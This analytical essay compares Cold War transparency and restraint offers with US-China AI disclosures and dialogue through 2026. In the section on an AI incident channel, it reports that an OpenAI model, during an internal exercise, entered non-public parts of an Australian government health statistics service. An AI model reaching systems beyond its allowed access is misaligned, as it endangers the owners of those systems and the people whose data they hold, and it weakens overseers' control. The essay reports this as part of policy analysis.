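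Coe and Vaynman find that the trade-off undermined arms control between the great powers after the First World War, between the superpowers in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. In an appendix, they extend the model to two states that may both arm, and the main results still hold. In a paper in Kreps and colleagues' RAND collection on the AI race, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the problem to be severe for AI. Military and civilian systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets.

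### Looking without permission

The first U-2 crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956 and photographed the naval shipyards at Leningrad. Another flew over Moscow the next day. CIA officials had told Eisenhower that the Soviets would probably not detect the planes, but Soviet radar operators picked them up and fighters tried to reach them. Moscow protested on 10 July, and Eisenhower suspended the flights that evening. He admitted that if the Soviets had done the same to the United States, "the reaction would be drastic".

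The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers, but the July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found none. With this evidence, the White House turned down requests for more B-52 bombers. In this case, discovering Soviet weakness led the United States to arm less, as advocates of openness would hope. The American missile build-up of the 1960s showed that such discoveries do not always have this effect.

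Spying also reassured fewer people than an open exchange could have. When the CIA gave Congress lower estimates of Soviet bombers in November 1956, it could not reveal its sources, and some members suspected that the White House had ordered the lower numbers to save money. The Soviet Union got no reassurance, since it received no photographs in return and learned that American planes could fly over its territory without its consent.

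The CIA eventually flew 24 U-2 missions over the Soviet Union, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot one down, and a summit in Paris collapsed soon afterwards. Khrushchev's position on inspection had hardly changed since Geneva. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* reports that he said controls must wait until disarmament was complete, when countries would be "open" anyway.

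Satellites then provided much of the mutual observation Eisenhower had proposed. American Heritage describes how both superpowers flew reconnaissance satellites for decades and chose to tolerate each other's. They did so without signing an agreement.

### The treaty of 1992

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in 1989 as a plan for flights between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about openness. As Jones recounts, the first two rounds of talks, in Ottawa and Budapest, failed because of officials on both sides. American intelligence agencies wanted to use far better sensors than other countries had, and the Soviet military obstructed real transparency.

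Bush made his intelligence agencies back down. The Soviet military held out until August 1991, when a coup against Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev failed and opponents of the plan lost their posts. Negotiations resumed in Vienna, and the countries signed the treaty in March 1992. It entered into force on 1 January 2002, after Russia and Belarus ratified it.

The treaty dealt with the trade-off through detailed limits:

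- Each country had a quota of flights that it must accept every year. It was 42 for the United States, and 42 for Russia and Belarus together.
- The best cameras could distinguish objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Radar images could be no sharper than three metres.
- The visiting country gave 72 hours' notice, and its hosts could inspect the aircraft and ride along.
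- A country could restrict a flight for reasons of air safety, but not to protect a secret.
- Any member could obtain a copy of the pictures from any flight.

Several things had changed since 1955. Satellites had already photographed most of what the planes would see, so each flight revealed less. The Soviet Union had also acquired submarines and mobile missiles that an attacker could not reliably locate from old photographs. In the numerical example, both changes raise the number of flights the inspected state can accept. The purpose was also more modest, since members wanted general confidence that nobody was preparing an attack and did not need a high chance of catching each violation of an arms limit.

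These changes made a treaty possible but were not enough to produce one. The Soviet military was still resisting in 1991, even though satellites had been in orbit for three decades. The timing of the breakthrough suggests that politics in Moscow was decisive. This fits the argument of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, as New Books Network (2026) summarises it, that domestic upheaval can make arms control possible. Jones also credits the smaller European countries, which had no satellites and stood to learn the most.

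### Why the two largest members left

The United States announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in May 2020 and left that November. It accused Russia of limiting flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, and along part of the border with Georgia. American officials also said that Russia appeared to be using the flights to pick out infrastructure in the United States and Europe for possible missile strikes. The Soviet Union had made nearly the same complaint in 1955, when it objected that flights would help identify targets.

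Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their pictures to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, a paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists Open Skies among abandoned agreements that had made East-West relations more predictable.

The United States could lose little by leaving the Open Skies Treaty because it had excellent satellites. Its European allies, many of which wanted it to stay, depended more on the flights. When any such exchange becomes acceptable because it reveals little new, its strongest members can do without it, and they may leave when relations get worse and the reassurance would be most useful.

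### China's case against equal transparency

China makes a more general version of the Soviet argument. Its diplomats have long argued that openness about the number and location of weapons favours the strong, and that openness about intentions and policy matters more. China has followed this approach since 16 October 1964, when it declared on the day of its first nuclear test that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. It still makes that promise but does not publish the size of its arsenal.

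Secrecy has a military purpose for a country with few weapons. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang has argued that China's nuclear deterrent depended on uncertainty, because an attacker that did not know how many missiles China had could not be confident of destroying them all. In the numerical example, China would be the state with 20 bases. Chinese officials apply similar reasoning to arms control. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China would happily join talks with the United States and Russia if the Americans first reduced their arsenal to China's level.

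The argument is sound but limited, because it requires rivals to rely on declared intentions, which are not credible by themselves. The case for secrecy also weakens as China grows stronger. The Pentagon estimated that China's nuclear stockpile was in the low 200s in 2020 and above 600 warheads in 2024. A country with more weapons can show more of them with less risk, and a rival that sees the number rising without explanation is likely to assume the worst.

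A rival learns more from a promise about intentions if the promise changes how the forces look. China traditionally kept most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. This made a sudden first strike harder but was little disadvantage to a country that meant to use the weapons only in retaliation. The practice therefore supported China's no-first-use promise better than repeating the promise would have, and China did not have to publish a list of its bases. But outsiders could only partly confirm the practice, and China can change it without telling anyone.

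## Which other pairings of strength and restraint worked, and which failed?

Eisenhower's two offers had the same weakness, because under each the Soviet Union would have given up more than the United States. Seven later cases vary more in what the sender gave up. A case counts as a success here if the rival responded with restraint of its own. Few of the seven fully paired strength with reassurance. One speech contained almost no reassurance, and some offers came without any new show of strength.

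### Gilpatric's speech, 1961

On 21 October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the American deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, told a business audience in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States had more nuclear strength than the Soviet Union. According to excerpts in Time magazine, he said it had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in flight, and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. He added that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviets could by striking first.

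Gilpatric recalled in an interview with the broadcaster WGBH that he and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had realised by February or March 1961 that the supposed "missile gap" was in America's favour. They wanted to reassure allies and show Khrushchev that Washington did not feel weak after the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba that April. Officials also gave detailed briefings to NATO governments, some of which they knew Soviet agents had penetrated.

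Gilpatric gave Khrushchev one sentence of reassurance, that the United States did not seek to resolve disputes by violence, and immediately followed it with a warning. He also announced faster deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and more production capacity for Minuteman missiles, which was the opposite of restraint. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had, but he now learned that the Americans knew too and were saying so publicly.

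The Soviet reaction to Gilpatric's speech is hard to separate from earlier plans. Nine days after the speech, the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested, but Khrushchev had already announced the test on 17 October. He had also dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement that day, so the speech cannot have caused that either.

Historians disagree about whether the speech contributed to Khrushchev's decision in the spring of 1962 to put missiles in Cuba. If he wanted to correct the imbalance that the Americans had just publicized, placing medium-range missiles near American cities was quicker than building more intercontinental ones. But he also feared another invasion of Cuba and resented the American missiles in Turkey. His memoirs present the defence of Cuba as the main purpose and the balance of power as a further benefit. Even if the imbalance was decisive, the American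 build-up may have worried him more than the speech about it.

### Kennedy's test halt, 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union. He said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow. He disclosed no new capability, but after the crisis few people could mistake the offer for weakness.

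The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the following months "the Kennedy experiment" and treated them as a trial of the ideas behind GRIT. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev said he had halted production of strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could monitor the other from a distance because such explosions are hard to hide. Underground tests, which the Americans thought they could not monitor without inspections on Soviet soil, stayed legal.

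Neither side gave up much at first. Etzioni acknowledged that the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and needed time to study the results. The Soviet Union was already relying more on missiles than on bombers. By Kydd's standard, even a hostile government could have taken either step. Etzioni thought the steps had mainly psychological value.

There are good reasons to doubt that the speech caused the treaty. Khrushchev had agreed to receive American and British negotiators before Kennedy spoke, and the three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev was falling out with China. Some critics of the treaty said that the American and Soviet governments signed it only because it let them keep testing underground, which they did for decades.

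Advocates of such gestures, including one quoted in *Unilateral Initiatives*, pointed out that the arms race itself had grown out of unilateral steps by each side. The comparison is imperfect, because a rival has a reason to match a state that arms but may take advantage of one that disarms instead of following it. Moscow did not exploit Kennedy's restraint, but the exchange of gestures still stopped within months. Etzioni attributed this to the administration's belief that public hopes for further agreements were too high, to objections from allies, especially West Germany, and to the approaching election year.

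### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence. Nixon (1969) also promised to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the first use of such weapons in war, and assured Americans that the decision would not leave them vulnerable to surprise. The United States could give up biological weapons more easily than most countries because it had a large nuclear arsenal.

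The United States kept its word, disposing of its biological agents and munitions between 1970 and 1972 while American and foreign reporters watched (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). In August 1972 four Soviet officials visited former weapons laboratories that were about to become a cancer research centre. Their leader, Health Minister Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was fair, whatever his motive, because a tour of one site could not rule out a secret laboratory somewhere else.

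In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. By then the Soviet government had already decided to create a very large secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs more useful as weapons. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants under civilian cover.

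Nixon's decision probably did not cause this. The Soviet General Staff believed the United States was ahead in most military fields. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted to close the Soviet Union's wide gap with the West in biology and knew that the military had more money than medicine. He supposedly said that nobody in the party's Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

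American intelligence also undermined the reassurance by feeding the Soviet Union false stories, some through a double agent, that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. The Bangor Daily News (2012) reported that Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg think this may have led to a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists much the same. Zilinskas believes the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over, but did not necessarily tell decision-makers. Reassurance can fail when it has to pass through officials in the rival country whose budgets depend on the threat.

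### Reagan's offer to share missile defence, 1986

In 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, some of them based in space. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, suggested that the United States might strike first and use its defences to block retaliation. For example, a shield that could stop 100 warheads would do little against 1,000, but it could stop all those left after an American first strike had destroyed 900.

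Reagan tried to reassure the Soviet Union by offering to share the benefits of strategic defence. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Reykjavik summit on 11 October 1986 records that he proposed doing this through a treaty that would also eliminate offensive ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer to share seriously, because the United States would not let his country have oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. He thought giving away advanced technology would take "a second American Revolution".

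Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought that others would not get the benefits. Earlier in the meeting he had reminded Gorbachev of the American offer in the Baruch Plan. He may well have been sincere, but another president would have to keep the promise years later, and it required nothing of the United States in 1986. Gorbachev's best evidence about whether the United States would share technology was its export policy, which suggested that it would not.

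Gorbachev instead asked both countries to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, for at least ten years, and to confine their research to the laboratory. He claimed that SDI did not worry him militarily, but said he could not persuade his people and allies to accept deep cuts while Washington was destroying the treaty. Reagan refused to keep SDI in the laboratory, and the summit ended the next day without an agreement. In December 1987, the two leaders signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to SDI.

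### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

At Reykjavik, Reagan also made the more practical proposal of settling the dispute over how to verify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the treaty in 1974 but never ratified it because of that dispute.

The Americans wanted to measure explosions with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Scientists use electrical pulses to measure how fast the cable shortens, and calculate the size of the explosion from that speed. Soviet officials preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance, which did not require foreigners at their test site.

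In 1988 American and Soviet scientists tried out their methods together, measuring an American nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August and a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, in September. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), Washington hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX. Each government risked revealing some of its secrets by letting the other's scientists set up instruments beside a nuclear test, and got the same access in return.

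The restraint was modest. Both countries had long said they respected the 150-kiloton limit, and the White House insisted in its statement that the United States must keep testing. But the experiment settled a dispute that had lasted 14 years. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits it with making ratification possible in 1990. The experiment also gave scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories their first chance to work together. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, valued the personal contact with American physicists more than the procedures they developed.

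### The cuts of autumn 1991

During the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, Washington did not know for a while who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. President Bush wanted to act faster than treaty negotiations would allow, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. A small group of officials prepared unilateral cuts in three weeks.

President George H. W. Bush announced the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives on 27 September 1991. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) lists his pledges on tactical nuclear weapons, which are mostly short-range weapons for use in battle. The United States would eliminate all its ground-launched ones, remove those on surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stockpile of gravity bombs by about two thirds. Susan Koch, who worked on the initiatives at the National Security Council,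 said most of the cuts did not depend on a Soviet response (quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*). Bush still challenged Moscow to take comparable steps, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts on 5 October.

The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Koch (2018) notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the United States has made no other numerical reduction so large in so short a time. But Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the pledges were not legally binding and that neither side could verify them. American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its share.

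The lack of verification mattered less than usual because both leaders wanted the cuts anyway. Tactical weapons scattered across a disintegrating Soviet Union were a danger to Moscow as well as Washington. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, leaving little use for nuclear artillery in central Europe. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush was also adopting proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, so Gorbachev needed little persuasion.

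### The THAAD briefings, 2016

After North Korea tested a nuclear device in January 2016 and launched a long-range rocket in February, South Korea and the United States began formal talks on deploying THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles. China complained that THAAD's powerful radar could see into its territory. On 29 March the American deputy secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said he hoped China would accept a technical briefing. NDTV reported that he acknowledged China might not believe American assurances and offered to explain the system's technology and specifications.

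China declined the next day. The Korea Times' *China snubs US offer of talks on missile shield in S. Korea* (2016) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Hong Lei as saying that the deployment was "not a simple technical issue" but a strategic one. Washington was still seeking talks in May. In July it agreed with Seoul to deploy the system, and tensions rose between China and South Korea (Snyder and Byun, *China-Korea Relations*, 2016).

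A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2016) argued that China would lose nothing by attending the briefing. It also argued that because THAAD was less capable than another interceptor the United States might have put in South Korea, the choice suggested that Washington was not trying to undermine China's nuclear deterrent. That is reasonable evidence of intentions, but China worried about how THAAD's radar could help American missile defences elsewhere and about what might follow the deployment. The radar has a long-range mode, and no briefing could stop its operators from switching to it later. China may also have thought that discussing specifications would mean accepting the deployment in principle.

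In 2017 China put economic pressure on South Korea. That October, under a new president, Seoul said it was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join a wider American missile defence system, and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. Relations began to recover even though the existing battery stayed in place. Both governments wanted to end the quarrel by then, but Seoul's statements also addressed the future deployments that China feared, which the American briefing had not done.

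### The seven cases compared

| Case | What the sender revealed | What it offered | Cost to the sender | Could the rival check? | How the rival responded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gilpatric, 1961 | Nuclear superiority | One sentence of reassurance | None | No | No restraint; link to the missiles in Cuba disputed |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Nothing new | A halt to atmospheric tests | Low | Yes, from a distance | Matching gestures and a partial test ban |
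| Nixon, 1969 | Former weapons laboratories | An end to biological weapons | A class of weapons it could do without | Only in part | Signed a ban but secretly expanded its programme |
| Reagan, 1986 | Plans for a missile shield | To share the shield later | None at the time | No | Refused |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | The size of a nuclear test | Equal access to test sites | Some risk to secrets | Yes, on site | Gave the same access and ratified a treaty |
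| Bush, 1991 | Nothing new | Deep cuts in tactical weapons | Many weapons, but of falling value | Hardly | Announced similar cuts within eight days |
| THAAD, 2016 | A planned deployment | A technical briefing | Low | Not independently | Declined |

Three of the seven cases succeeded (1963, 1988 and 1991). With so few cases, a feature can seem important by chance. A feature unrelated to success and present in three randomly chosen cases would still coincide with at least two of the three successes 37% of the time.

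The cases are also famous, and people tend to forget gestures that a rival ignored. Six of the seven took place between Washington and Moscow. A simple count hides partial successes, too. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), Dmitry Stefanovich discusses Russia's 2019 moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. The moratorium eventually failed, mostly because others did not reciprocate, but Stefanovich thinks it slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat while it lasted.

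### Which features went with success?

In these cases, visible sacrifice predicted success less well than the theory of costly signals suggests. Nixon publicly gave up a whole class of weapons and failed to persuade Moscow, while Kennedy gave up tests he did not need at the time and got a treaty. The theory can explain Nixon's failure, because many Soviet officials believed the United States had avoided the sacrifice by moving its weapons work to universities and private companies. Kennedy's success is harder to explain this way.

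A better explanation is that the pairings worked when they addressed what the rival actually feared. Reagan offered Gorbachev technology and Blinken offered the Chinese government information, but both recipients wanted limits on what the United States could do. The 1988 experiment addressed the problem that was holding up the treaty, and the 1991 cuts covered weapons that worried both governments. This pattern is partly hindsight, however, because it is easier to say what a rival feared after it has accepted an offer.

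The rival could properly verify restraint in only two cases, 1963 and 1988, and both succeeded. The 1991 success suggests that states can do without verification when neither has much to gain by cheating. Soviet scientists and generals, by contrast, saw much to gain from new biological weapons, and a laboratory is far easier to hide than an atmospheric explosion.

All three successes also gave the rival an easy way to reciprocate. The Soviet Union could match Kennedy by not testing, host the second half of the 1988 experiment, and make cuts similar to those on Bush's list. By contrast, Gilpatric offered Khrushchev no step to match. But steps that are easy to copy may also be easy to fake. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in bad faith.

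Bidgood and Revill recommend acting when both states are at a similar stage of modernising their weapons. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had both just finished large series of tests, but in 1969 the United States was closing a mature programme while Soviet biologists were hoping to start a new one. They also recommend discussing an initiative privately with the rival first, as Bush did when he telephoned Gorbachev before announcing his cuts, so that the rival is less likely to dismiss it as propaganda.

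A leader who is ready to respond seems necessary but not sufficient. Gorbachev turned down Reagan's shield in 1986, yet he agreed to the joint experiment and matched Bush's cuts, so the offer mattered too. Gorbachev also made an offer that the United States did not take up. Bidgood and Revill recount that he declared a halt to Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985 until the end of the year, and promised to extend it if the United States stopped too. This was similar to Kennedy's halt but also covered underground tests. Reagan kept testing, and told Gorbachev at Reykjavik that neither a moratorium nor a complete ban was likely in the foreseeable future.

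Another difference between the successes and failures is more troubling for anyone who wants to pair restraint with a disclosure. In 1961, 1986 and 2016, the sender was revealing or planning a capability that might weaken the rival's ability to retaliate, and each time the reassurance failed. None of the successes involved such a capability, and they may have worked partly because the rival had no new cause for alarm. Kennedy came closest to joining strength with restraint, but he waited until eight months after the missile crisis, and nobody can tell whether Khrushchev would have responded the same way to the same offer during the crisis.

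## How have the United States and China reacted to each other's AI advances and assurances?

The United States and China have not yet tried fully pairing AI capability disclosures with reassurance. Companies have made most of the disclosures, while governments have given most of the assurances, often months later and on other subjects. The two countries' reactions still give some idea of how each would respond to a planned pairing, as long as the effects of a disclosure are separated from what would have happened anyway.

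### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. The match was a research milestone and a publicity event, but Xiao (2025) found that Chinese military researchers read AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

They had some grounds for this. In 2014 the Pentagon had announced a strategy of preserving its military lead through new technology, including autonomous systems. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report on Chinese military thinking about AI, explains that AlphaGo impressed Chinese strategists because it suggested that a machine could do the kind of planning war requires. But the American government had not built AlphaGo, so it had no reason to prepare a reassurance.

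AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and two months later China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* that AlphaGo was a kind of Sputnik moment. But the government had already made AI a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of 2015, and it issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, probably too soon after AlphaGo's earlier match in Seoul to have been a response to it. AlphaGo probably raised the ambitions of this existing programme and drew the military's attention to it.

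### DeepSeek's R1 and Washington

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several benchmarks. A week later the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" and told American companies to be "laser-focused on competing to win", though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI.

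Much of what looks like the American response to R1 began before its release. On 3 January, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that fiscal year. On 13 January, the Biden administration published broad new limits on chip exports. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project of up to $500 billion, the day after R1 came out, but a project that size must have been planned earlier.

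The reactions that R1 clearly caused were narrower. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, Texas barred it from state devices, and members of Congress proposed a similar ban for federal devices. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Officials discussed this step in the days after R1's release, but Reuters reported that the discussions had begun under Biden. R1 probably strengthened a case that officials were already making.

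DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so Americans could inspect it and run it on their own computers. This openness did little to reassure officials in Washington, who worried about what data DeepSeek's app sent to China and whether the company had trained R1 on the output of American models. It also did nothing to ease the larger worry that the American lead was smaller than people had thought. In the race models, news that a rival is close makes both sides compete harder. Trump's remark fits that prediction, but the spending plans do not, because most of them came before the news about R1.

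### Whom did the Mythos announcement reassure?

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 came closer to pairing capability disclosure with reassurance. The company published benchmark results and warned about the model's ability to find software flaws. It also withheld the model from the public and gave access to a limited group of organisations, so that defenders could repair their systems first.

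Organisations with access had the most reason to feel reassured. Some of the benefit also reached China, because computers there run many of the same programs and a repair protects everyone who installs it. (A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which is bad news for anyone who updates slowly.)

The Chinese government had much less reason to be reassured. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it also stopped serving companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. Chinese banks and ministries therefore could not use Mythos to search their own systems for vulnerabilities, and Beijing could not check whether American intelligence agencies were using it to look for ways into those systems. Keeping the model from the public reduced the danger from criminals, but Beijing could learn little about American intentions from the restriction,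 because the United States would also have wanted to limit access if it planned to use such a model against China.

The announcement also alarmed Americans. In May 2026, a Carnegie Endowment commentary noted that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that AI could be used for large-scale attacks on American banks. The commentary predicted that Chinese models would soon have similar abilities and gave this as a reason for official talks.

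AI was on the agenda when Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing five weeks after the Mythos announcement. The announcement may have been part of the reason, but Trump had been planning the visit since the previous autumn, and experts from the two countries were already discussing AI risks. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an unofficial meeting in Dubai in November 2025, where more than 30 participants worked on a way to rank AI risks and on what each side meant by "loss of control".

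It is even harder to show that Mythos made Chinese laboratories speed up. They were trying to match the leading American models long before April, so their later progress would be weak evidence. In Ding's model of warnings, a rival may treat such an announcement as news of progress and accelerate. Testing this would require evidence that a laboratory changed its schedule after 7 April, for example by bringing forward a training run. China's official accounts of the September and November summits do not mention Mythos, and the concerns they record from Xi, about misuse and human control, would make sense without it.

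### Human control of nuclear weapons

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks failed to deliver meaningful progress, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss risks, while the Chinese delegation used the talks to object to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the governments agreed that August to hold a second round. That round did not take place before President Biden left office.

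At their November 2024 meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting.

The statement was a weak signal of intentions. American policy already required a human decision, so the United States gave up nothing, and neither country could inspect the other's command system. Even a hostile government would be unlikely to want software to start a nuclear war on its own. The statement was useful because it ruled out a danger that neither country wanted and gave officials agreed language to build on. It did not cover AI that warns of an attack or recommends targets, which could influence a human decision without replacing it.

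### The dialogue of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following week, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*). A contributor to a forum published by Stanford's DigiChina, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thought that new institutions for handling the two countries' mutual vulnerabilities were among the summit's most important results, though they attracted less attention than trade. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

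American supporters of the dialogue also had to persuade people at home that it was worthwhile. In July, former American officials argued that talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may win over sceptics in Congress, but Chinese officials read it too. Dulles similarly hoped that Open Skies would give Washington insight into the Soviet Union, which helped justify Khrushchev's suspicion of the proposal.

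The first exchange under the new arrangement took place in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was convenient because the officials were already meeting. But discussing AI safety alongside tariffs also makes it harder to keep concessions on one from being traded for concessions on the other.

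Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. According to the official account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should each use their own strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent its misuse. Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the dialogue should continue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) then announced another round of dialogue for November and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

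In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But when Trump agreed to the channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

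### What would an alert prove?

An incident channel is a modest form of reassurance. If one country's model gets out of control and damages systems in the other, the first country's government can call to say that nobody ordered an attack. Such a channel could matter quite soon. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that in June, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the computers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence.

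An alert that only calls an attack an accident is weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The alert is more informative if it arrives before the other side has noticed anything, since an attacker would lose by warning its victim. Technical evidence that the victim could compare with its own records would also help. But such an alert also discloses something about what the model can do, so the sender may hesitate.

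According to EconoTimes, the two governments have not said who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, who wrote about the channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worried that without shared criteria one country could still mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

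Yuyuan Tantian, a prominent social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the same gaps filled. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* said that the governments first needed a common definition of a major risk, and should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do about a country that failed to report. The article also cited a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specific problems in November. These views do not commit Beijing to anything, but they suggest that the channel's vagueness is not simply a Chinese preference.

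### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", their name for the relationship they want. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and did not want AI to act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

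If both governments accept this, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. But the official Chinese account, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi says only that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times.

The accounts also differ on other points:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
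| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Agenda for November | Testing before release, human authority over important decisions, alerts | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Military use | A human in every military decision that AI makes | Not mentioned |
| Safety rules | Agreement to develop them together | More communication and coordination |

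CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the Trump administration prefers. In the Chinese accounts, Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence. The difference in names may be harmless, but it would matter more if the governments also disagreed about which systems the dialogue covers.

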